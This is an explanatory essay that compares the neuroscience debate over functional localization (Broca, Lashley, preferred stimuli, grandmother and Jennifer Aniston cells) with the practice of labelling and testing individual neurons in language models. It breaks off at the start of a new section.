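# What the debate over functional localization in neuroscience implies for labelling neurons in language models

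## What localization means in brains and in language models

Functional localization is the claim that a particular mental function, such as producing speech or recognizing a face, depends on a particular part of the brain. Physicians, anatomists and psychologists have argued about it for two centuries. They have disagreed about which part does what, and about what researchers can infer about a part of the brain from an injury, an electrode or a scan. Several inferences that seemed safe turned out to be wrong.

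Researchers now make the same kind of claim about language models. A language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing many small computing units called neurons, after the cells in the brain. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what goes on inside such networks, give these units short labels, such as "Colorado neuron" or "Titanic neuron". Each label rests on an inference much like a neurologist's, but interpretability researchers have far better access to what they study. As Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* points out, they can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Nobody can do all this with a brain. How much this access reduces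 the difficulties of localization is an open question, and judging it requires some knowledge of both fields.

### The dispute over the brain

Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists thought the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, was a single undifferentiated organ involved in everything from solving equations to walking, according to *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*. The German physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) instead proposed 27 faculties, including cunning, parental love and poetic talent, each with its own organ in the brain. He also believed that a large organ pushed out the skull above it, so an examiner could read a person's character from the bumps on their head.

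This was phrenology, which Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) tested in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*. They measured scalp curvature at about 41,000 points in head scans of 5,724 people and looked for correlations with questionnaire answers that could stand in for Gall's faculties, such as lifetime number of sexual partners for "amativeness" and beef intake for destructiveness. They did this partly as a joke, but the statistics were serious, and they found no significant effects. They also found that the shape of the scalp had almost nothing to do with the folding of the cortex beneath it. They nevertheless call Gall's underlying idea, that the brain has functionally discrete modules, prescient. That idea was worth testing, but the shape of the scalp was useless for testing it.

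Brain injuries were a better tool for locating functions. In Paris in 1861, the physician Ernest Auburtin was defending the view that speech is located in the frontal lobes. He had pressed a blade lightly against the exposed frontal lobe of a man who had shot himself, and the man stopped speaking mid-word until the pressure was released. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015) retells the episode. A few days after hearing Auburtin speak, the surgeon Paul Broca found a dying man on his own ward, Louis Victor Leborgne, who had been unable to talk for 21 years.

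Broca argued first from behaviour and then from anatomy. Some patients understand what people say to them and move their tongue and lips freely, but cannot produce more than a few syllables. He argued that a faculty that can be lost on its own must be a separate faculty. He then reasoned that if damage to any convolution (fold of the cortex) could abolish speech, speech had no seat, and the other faculties probably had none either. If the damage was always in the same convolution, that convolution was the seat of speech, and the principle of localization held. He also allowed for results in between. At the first patient's autopsy, he found the lesion towards the back of the left frontal lobe. He concluded that the third frontal convolution "seems indispensable to the exercise of the faculty of articulate language" (reprinted in Hektoen International, 2021). In November, a second patient,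 aged 84, was found to have a lesion in the same spot.

This argument has two weaknesses. Broca himself recognized the first, saying that the greatest obstacle to localizing functions was that nobody had a good analysis of what the functions are. He could not decide whether his patients had lost an intellectual faculty or a fine form of muscular coordination, and an autopsy could hardly settle it. The second weakness, which took longer to identify, is that the place whose destruction abolishes speech need not be the place that produces it. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues mapped Leborgne's lesion, from scans of his preserved brain, onto an atlas of the brain's connections in 129 healthy adults, and found that the damage also cut connections to areas far from the lesion. A symptom can arise because a distant area has lost its input, or because two intact areas are no longer connected.

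The most determined opponent of localization was the American psychologist Karl Lashley, in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930). He removed or cut parts of the cortex of rats and tested what they could still learn and remember. Small lesions produced no symptoms or only temporary ones. With larger lesions, the amount of memory lost grew with the extent of the injury and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location. Lashley admitted that this could mean either that the cells for a habit are scattered widely and evenly or that no cells specialize in it. He clearly preferred the second explanation, and compared the cortex to an electric sign, where patterns of letters pass over a fixed bank of lamps and no lamp belongs to any letter. By 1950, after 33 years of searching for the memory trace, he joked that the evidence seemed to prove that learning "is just not possible" (quoted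 in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*). His considered position, as *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarizes it, was that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex. This is milder than his reputation suggests, because it implies that such areas exist.

Neither side of the debate over functional localization won outright. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, responds selectively to language. Yet many neurons in the frontal lobes of monkeys respond to several aspects of a task at once, and what they respond to changes with the context. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence to mean that whether single cells carry meaning, or only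 patterns across many cells do, depends on the region and the task.

### What a lesion, an electrode and a scan measure

A lesion is an area of damaged or missing tissue. If a person loses an ability after a lesion, the loss bears directly on whether that tissue is necessary for the ability. But researchers studying natural injuries cannot choose the site or extent of the damage, and they often examine it long after it occurred. Broca's patient Leborgne became paralysed on his right side during his years in hospital, so his brain may have been more damaged when Broca examined it in 1861 than when he lost his speech.

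In a single-cell recording, an experimenter places a fine electrode in or beside one neuron and records its electrical impulses. This gives precise evidence about when that cell fires. But an electrode reaches only a handful of cells out of billions, and the subject sees only the stimuli the experimenter prepared, so a cell that fires for one picture in a hundred might fire as strongly for something that wasn't shown.

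Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can safely scan the whole brain, but it measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Each voxel, the smallest unit of volume in a scan, combines the activity of a very large number of neurons. An active voxel therefore indicates that activity in that volume increased during the task, but not which cells were responsible or whether the person could have done the task without them.

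### The neuron in a language model

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each layer's attention heads move information between tokens. Its feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token separately, and the MLP's hidden units are the neurons that researchers label.

The oldest kind of artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, for which the sum is 0.666. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666.

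Many recent language models use a gated version, with an activation of

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

Here x is the layer's input, read from the residual stream, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. g·x measures how far the input points in the direction g, and u·x does the same for u. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The first factor, SiLU(g·x), acts as a gate on the second, u·x. If g·x is 3 and u·x is 2, SiLU(g·x) is about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. If g·x is −3 and u·x is 2, SiLU(g·x) is only about −0.14 and the activation is about −0.3.

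The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a third list of weights, its fixed output vector. When the activation a is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of w, so the same neuron can push the model in two opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, distinguish four combinations of sign (gate positive or negative, input positive or negative) and find that these sometimes have quite different functions. The choice of which direction to call "positive" is a convention, since flipping the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

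So a neuron has an input side, the contexts that activate it, and an output side, the vector it adds, and a label may describe either. The two can agree. In Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the comparison of input and output weights in 12 models turned up many neurons that strengthen the very direction they respond to, mostly in the early and middle layers, while later layers tend towards neurons that weaken it. They can also differ, as in a neuron that responds to Ireland and writes something closer to Dublin. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a case where the difference matters. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and again when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.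 An automatic description of the contexts in which it fires does not mention John. (How researchers produce such descriptions is a subject of its own.)

### Why the neuron is a natural unit

Any list of numbers has one axis for each number. Those axes aren't necessarily meaningful, because someone might be able to rotate the whole coordinate system without changing what the network does.

A language model reads its residual stream through products such as g·x. If a rotation R turns both g and x, the product is unchanged, because (Rg)·(Rx) = g·x. So if we rotate every vector that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way, the model computes the same function with different numbers. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) states the general rule that the adjacent weights can absorb any global rotation. Nothing in the network's design therefore gives the 500th number in the residual stream a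 meaning of its own.

The argument fails inside the MLP layer, because SiLU and ReLU act on each number separately. For example, if two ungated neurons have totals of 1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees before applying ReLU makes the totals 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The nonlinearity ties the computation to these particular axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) likewise places a transformer's privileged axes inside branches such as the MLP rather than in the coordinates of the residual stream.

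The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately, which may nudge features towards the axes even where the architecture doesn't favour any particular axes. de Varda and colleagues tested this in 12 models. They matched each unit of one model's hidden representation to its most similar unit in another model, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but appeared in every pair of models, so the axes of the residual stream are slightly better than arbitrary. Even a privileged basis guarantees only that a neuron is a real unit of the computation, not that it corresponds to anything with a name in English.

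The neurons in an MLP layer can still be reordered without changing its output. Swapping two neurons, along with each one's g, u and w, only changes the order of the terms in a sum. The number 2,760 in "neuron 2,760 of layer 28" therefore only identifies the neuron, and neuron 2,761 is no closer to it than any other neuron in the layer. The layer number does carry information, since early layers feed later ones, but a neuron's position within a layer has no spatial meaning. In a brain, neighbouring cells share a blood supply, so one stroke damages them together, and one voxel pools their signals. A good part of the ambiguity in brain evidence comes from this physical proximity, which has no counterpart within an MLP layer.

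### Four terms

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example, which Nick Cammarata describes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image classifier that fired for the faces of cats and also for the front ends of cars. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Polysemantic neurons would then be a normal by-product. Cammarata was once persuaded of this hypothesis but now disputes it.

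A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to represent a language model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes a version that turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector h = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), then approximates x as W_dec·h + b_dec. These features are also candidates for labels, but they belong to the autoencoder rather than the language model.

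*Ablation* means switching off a neuron or other component, or replacing its value, and running the network again to see what changes. Feucht and Bau give the example of a scene classifier in which removing a single unit that responds to snow lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent.

### What "the Colorado neuron" can mean

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe a Colorado neuron in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Someone who reads that label might take it for any of four claims:

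1. The neuron responds to Colorado.
2. When the neuron fires, the model is processing Colorado.
3. The model needs the neuron in order to deal with Colorado.
4. It is the only neuron for Colorado.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The evidence that the neuron responds to Colorado is a record of its activations on texts about Colorado, much like an electrode recording. Labels can predict these activations well. When Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions to a judge model, it predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95 percent accuracy. But the comparison was with random text, and text about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from text about Wyoming.

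To show that a neuron's firing indicates Colorado, one has to look at everything that makes it fire. The neuron in question also fires, though rarely, for "Tornado". If a neuron fired on all of 100 passages about Colorado and on 100 about tornadoes, it would respond to Colorado every time, but half its firings would have nothing to do with the state. Brain imaging has the same difficulty because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes, individual neural systems are not uniquely associated with specific cognitive functions.

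Recordings alone, however many, cannot show that the model depends on the neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates information that a network represents from information that it uses, and only an intervention, such as a lesion or an ablation, can distinguish the two. The claim must also specify a task. Naming the state, recalling its capital and recognizing a mention of it are different functions, and a neuron might matter for one and not the others. Broca made the same complaint about functional analysis. Even a clear effect shows only that the component matters, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. It does not establish the component's causal role, which is what it contributes.

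Studying this neuron alone cannot show that it is the only neuron for Colorado, because that is a claim about all the other neurons too. Showing that the neuron is necessary isn't enough either, since several neurons can each be necessary for the same task, like the links of a chain. Checking all the other neurons is laborious in a network but impossible in a brain. The results so far suggest that claims to have found the only neuron for a fact will usually be wrong. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

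## Preferred stimuli and automated neuron labels

A label like "the Colorado neuron" describes, first of all, what makes the neuron fire. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have found such labels by recording from a single cell while showing the animal many stimuli. They name the cell after its *preferred stimulus*, the one that excites it most. Automated pipelines now label every neuron in a language model in much the same way. The old objections to this method also apply to these labels, though not all equally.

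### Naming a cell after what excites it most

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the cats small spots of light and dark, but the cells did not fire. According to *The life of the cortical column*, after several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot on a glass slide into the ophthalmoscope, the instrument that projected images into the eye, and the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint line of shadow that the edge of the slide cast across the retina, not to the dot.

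Hubel and Wiesel then projected bars at different positions and angles. According to *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus*, most cells in the primary visual cortex responded to bars in one region of the visual field and preferred one orientation. "Edge detector" is a fairly safe name for such a cell, because an experimenter can test the full 180-degree range of angles and plot every response, including the weak ones.

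Objects have no such range. Around 1970, Charles Gross and his colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, which they need to learn to tell things apart by sight. Some cells there responded specifically to the silhouette of a hand, or to a brush-like shape with many protrusions. But a hand is also a shape with protrusions, so it isn't obvious what a "hand cell" responds to.

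Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, carried out the first systematic survey of such cells with both simple and complex stimuli, including edges, bars and models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. When a cell responded to something, they tried to isolate the features responsible. Many cells were selective for shape, colour or texture. Others responded selectively to hands or faces, and these needed many features in the right configuration. Their preference also stayed the same when the image changed size or position, which protrusions alone would not explain.

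Even a careful survey finds only the best stimulus among those the experimenter tried. For example, in one of the monkey data sets in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, the experimenters recorded 122 cells and used 110 pictures of objects. Naming a cell after its best stimulus also leaves out its weaker responses. When a monkey has recently learned to recognize an object, most of the cells selective for it respond best to one view and gradually less as the object turns away from that view.

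Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, trace the search for preferred stimuli from Hubel and Wiesel to artificial networks. Networks allowed a new version of it. In 2009, as Feucht and Bau recount, Dumitru Erhan proposed starting from an arbitrary image and adjusting it step by step to raise one neuron's activation:

x* = argmax h(x), over all images x of a fixed overall magnitude

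Here h(x) is the neuron's activation on image x. This search isn't limited to a fixed set of images, so it partly answers the complaint about untried stimuli. But it finds only a peak, so it leaves out the weaker responses. Text also doesn't vary smoothly the way pixels do, and researchers who label neurons in language models have mostly gone back to searching existing passages.

### Labels written by a language model

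Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the method at OpenAI. It was Cammarata, now a defender of single neurons, who had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain them. The model under study was GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019. For each neuron, the procedure had four steps:

1. Run tens of thousands of short passages through GPT-2 XL, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep a handful of passages with the highest activations.
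2. Show GPT-4 these passages as lists of tokens, each with its activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages without their activations, and ask it to simulate the neuron by predicting a value from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

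If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

The score equals 1 when the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and is near 0 when the two are unrelated. A simulation whose values are all half the real ones still scores 1.

The choice of passages for step 4 matters because most neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages would often contain no firing at all, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI's team therefore mixed five top-activating passages with five random ones. They also devised a causal score by replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how far the model's predictions shifted. This took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

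OpenAI's own summary of the project gave results for all 307,200 neurons. It reported that a little over 1,000 had labels scoring at least 0.8 and conceded that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and scores fell in later layers and in larger subject models. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation, might fail on unusual text, and covers only what the neuron responds to. A neuron that fires on full stops might help produce a capital letter or count sentences, and the label wouldn't show which. Similarly, the label for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron missed the name that the neuron adds.

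Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce rebuilt the pipeline in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, at a cost of about 4.6 cents each. They took passages from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They labelled the strongest positive and strongest negative activations separately because the neurons in this model are gated.

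Their most effective improvement was to generate many candidate labels and keep the best. For the final database, a labelling model wrote 25 candidates and a simulator scored each one. In an example with five candidates for one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

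On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. Choi and colleagues give the average in the OpenAI project as 0.151, but the difference overstates the progress because the subject model, the passages and the simulator all changed. When the simulator was a larger general-purpose model rather than one trained for the task, the average fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the human ones.

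Weaker responses remained a problem because Choi and colleagues selected labels using 20 top-activating passages and only five random ones. They acknowledge that their labels do not represent a neuron's full behaviour, and some of the model behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Later pipelines vary in how well they deal with this. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description is too vague for a neuron with several unrelated triggers. Its pipeline splits an initial description into separate components, groups them, and revises each description against the neuron's activations. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a simpler procedure, in which a model is told to write one specific sentence, without hedging, from at most five top-activating samples.

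### Tests that the labels failed

Patterns in a neuron's top passages are easy to find but may not hold in other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, an earlier language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in each of several datasets and looked for a common theme. About 80 percent of these sets had one, but it often changed with the dataset. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for different things on three datasets, and the average neuron had about 2.5 different patterns. Randomly chosen directions in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as the neurons.

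Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English. Their units were coordinates of BERT's final-layer summary of a sentence, not MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect the individual axes to mean anything. That limits how far the result applies to MLP neurons, but reading ten sentences from one dataset is still not enough to label a neuron reliably.

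Different readers can also find different patterns in the same neuron. On Neuronpedia, a public website for neuron labels, one neuron in GPT-2 Small has four labels. One mentions sports scores, the phrase "is a" and the names of sports teams. The others are sport statistics, a "number that is smaller than the previous one", and phrases that say what something is. None of the four labels has a score for how well it fits the neuron.

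A neuron's weaker responses can show that its label is wrong even when the top passages all fit the label. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a text concerns running out of time, and most strongly when the text is about chess clocks. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, it fires on 1,000. It has an activation of 8 on 50 of the 60 passages about chess, and an activation of 2 on 950 passages about exams, train connections and tax deadlines. The top ten passages are all about chess, so the labelling model labels the neuron "chess".

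That label fits all ten passages. It also has good *precision*, the share of passages fitting the label on which the neuron fires, at 50 out of 60, or 83 percent. But its *recall*, the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. The missed firings add up to 1,900 units of activation (950 × 2), against 400 (50 × 8) for chess. A score from five top passages and five random ones would probably not reflect the missed firings, because five random passages have a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) of containing no firing.

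Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for real labels. They sampled 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels, the roughly 1,700 with scores of 0.8 or more. To find text that a label wrongly included, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To find text that a label missed, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label.

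Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the phrases that should have activated a neuron according to its label didn't. Average recall was 0.50, so half of what did activate a neuron fell outside its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a sentence about Wednesday but not for one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Among these 300 labels, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help predict which labels would do well.

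The two scores measure somewhat different things. OpenAI took 0.8 to mean that a label accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Some of the omissions may therefore be weak responses that OpenAI's label wasn't meant to cover. The wrong inclusions are harder to excuse, and Huang and colleagues show why the original score missed them. If a neuron fires only for "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If a fraction p of passages contain it, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. For p = 0.1 percent, that is roughly one in 200.

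They then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced neurons' activations with those from the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now output 2001. They made similar swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using groups of neurons with related labels. Except for numbers, swapping neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen ones. Choosing neurons by their measured activations on the relevant words worked far better than using the labels, which suggests that the model uses some of its neurons for these concepts but that the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

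Some labels were too vague to test without further interpretation. More than 30 percent contained the phrase "related to". Others had the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether that included question marks.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) evaluate the scores given to labels rather than the labels themselves. They argue that a good score should drop when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. For example, a neuron that fires for pets might be tested on six pictures showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

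| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. Only IoU picks out "pet" as the right label. A very common way to test a label is to show people the top-activating inputs and ask whether they fit it, but this measures only recall, so it cannot rule out a label that is too broad.

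Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores on real neurons. In one test they randomly removed half of the correct concept's labels from the data, and in the other they added random extra labels until there were twice as many. Only five scores reliably dropped in both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding the extra labels lowered correlation for 99.9 percent of neurons when they computed it on uniformly sampled inputs, but for only 60 percent when they used the mixture of top and random inputs that OpenAI had used. The failures were worst for neurons that fire rarely. They point out that passing both tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a score is good.

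### What changes when a network can be run on any text

Labels for parts of a language model depend on the stimuli used to find them, as they do in the brain. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. They built 54 artificial modules that each responded to a known theme, then tried to recover the themes with an automatic labelling method. The method recovered 88 percent of the themes when it used text from the matching dataset, and 67 percent when it used text from a randomly chosen dataset. A labelling model is unlikely to produce the label "mathematics" if the corpus contains no mathematics. Singh and colleagues also used the method to label fMRI voxels, by applying it to models that predict each voxel's response to language.

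The monkey experimenters had only 110 pictures, though, while Choi and colleagues had billions of tokens. Neuroscientists have narrowed this gap by training a network to predict a cell's responses and then screening millions of images on the network. But the image with the highest predicted response is only a prediction about the cell, which researchers still have to test in an animal. In a language model, researchers can run every test on the neuron itself.

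Cost is also becoming a weaker reason to examine only the strongest activations. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. It scores labels on passages from every tenth of the activation range and on passages where the feature is inactive, which would have immediately exposed the problem with the "chess" label.

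Researchers can also test a label by writing text meant to refute it. For "days of the week", they can try all seven days, then months, and then the word "weekly". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires more generally that a check be able to count against an explanation, because otherwise passing it is no evidence for the explanation. An explanation that stays the same when someone randomizes the network's weights fails for a similar reason. Bills and colleagues had already found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its label based on the neuron's responses.

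Tests that use model-written text are also biased. A model asked to write examples of "dog" will write about dogs, so the test will miss that the neuron also fires for cats. Oikarinen and colleagues find that scores based on generated text favour labels that are too narrow, while those based on top-activating passages favour labels that are too broad. A sound test therefore needs both written counterexamples, such as passages about Wyoming for the Colorado neuron, and a large random sample of ordinary text.

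A network's weights provide evidence about a neuron without any stimuli, and an electrode provides nothing comparable. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a way to break a neuron's weights into components that correspond to groups of vocabulary tokens, and to write descriptions from those components. The paper reports that these descriptions are more comprehensive than those from existing pipelines. It also tests them beyond the highest-activating passages usually used, on passages ranked 100 to 500 by activation and on a second corpus, with a language model judging which description better explains each passage. But even rank 500 is near the top for a neuron that fires on millions of passages.

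Researchers must still choose which text to use. In November 2026, Goodfire's researchers had recently argued that neurons are more interpretable than most people thought. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) objected that how interpretable neurons appear depends on the prompts and documents used. The writer argues that the research is meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and that labels that work on familiar text are of limited use for that. The writer asks for tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and on "glitch tokens" (rare tokens that make models behave strangely). The tests would also cover patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, such as a randomly generated sequence of observations whose next item it has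 to predict.

The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that the labels fail on such inputs. A label that failed on gibberish could still be right for news articles, just as an unusual picture wouldn't show that a hand cell doesn't respond to hands. But if someone wants to use a label to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour, it has to work on jailbreaks, and a random sample of web text will contain very few of them. The label could score very well on average over billions of ordinary tokens and still fail on every jailbreak.

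A researcher with an open model can test a neuron on more inputs, whereas the neuroscientist is left wondering how a neuron would have responded to the 111th picture. The post proposes that a label should help us predict what the model will do better than we could by reading the prompt.

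## Grandmother cells and neurons for a single concept

A neuron might fire for Colorado and for nothing else that anyone has tried, and the model could still have 500 more neurons like it. Neuroscientists know this problem from their debate, ongoing since the 1960s, about the *grandmother cell*, a hypothetical neuron that alone represents one person, object or concept.

### From a joke to a doctrine

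The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. A fictitious Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, finds the several thousand neurons that represent a patient's mother and removes them all, which erases the concept. He then worries that his peers will find "mother" too subjective, and moves on to grandmothers. Even in the joke, thousands of cells represent one person. The idea that a single cell represents each concept came later and is much easier to refute.

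The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had made a serious case for such cells in 1967. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed that vision works as a hierarchy, in which cells that respond to points of light feed cells that respond to lines, and these feed cells that respond to combinations of lines. Konorski extended the hierarchy upwards. People perceive faces and objects rather than edges and corners, so he expected the highest levels to contain cells for whole familiar things, which he called *gnostic units*, from the Greek for knowledge. He also pointed to patients who had lost the ability to recognize particular kinds of things after brain damage. He predicted cells for faces and limbs, and Gross's group found them in monkeys a few years later.

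But each face cell fired for several faces, so identifying a face requires combining the responses of multiple cells. If one cell fires for Anna and Ben, and another for Ben and Carla, then both firing together indicates Ben. This is a distributed code, in which each cell helps represent many things. Charles Sherrington had argued in 1940 for a "million-fold democracy" of this kind, against William James's older idea of a single "pontifical" cell.

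Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" of 1972 falls between grandmother cells and fully distributed codes. He suggested that the brain has a college of cardinals rather than one pope. In his view, only a small proportion of cells at the higher levels are active at any time, and "each of these says a lot when it is active". Researchers now call this a *sparse* code, and they measure sparseness as the fraction of stimuli to which a cell responds. If a person knows 20,000 things, a grandmother cell responds to one of them, while a cell in a fully distributed code responds to about half.

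### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded neurons in eight people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). Doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and had chosen the sites on medical grounds alone. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

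The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made any cell fire. Soon afterwards, they showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made a cell fire, to test whether the cell responded to a person or only to one photograph.

Over 21 sessions they recorded 993 units. Of these, 343 were signals from a single cell, and the other 650 were signals from several cells that the electrode could not separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired more than five standard deviations above the usual level. By this measure, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. Of these 132 units, 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

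The best known was a unit in one patient's hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, and the unit fired about five impulses for each of the seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It was otherwise almost silent, even for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a unit fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, for Berry dressed as Catwoman (but not for other Catwomen), and for her written name. The response to her name is striking because the letters look nothing like her face. Only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name.

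Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's firing matched what the patient thought the picture showed rather than two separate concepts.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects, and the researchers could test only a tiny portion of possible stimuli in half an hour. Finding an effective picture so quickly also suggested to them that each cell responded to others. When they tested the Aniston cell again the next day, it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. In another patient, a cell for Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda.

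### How many cells share a concept

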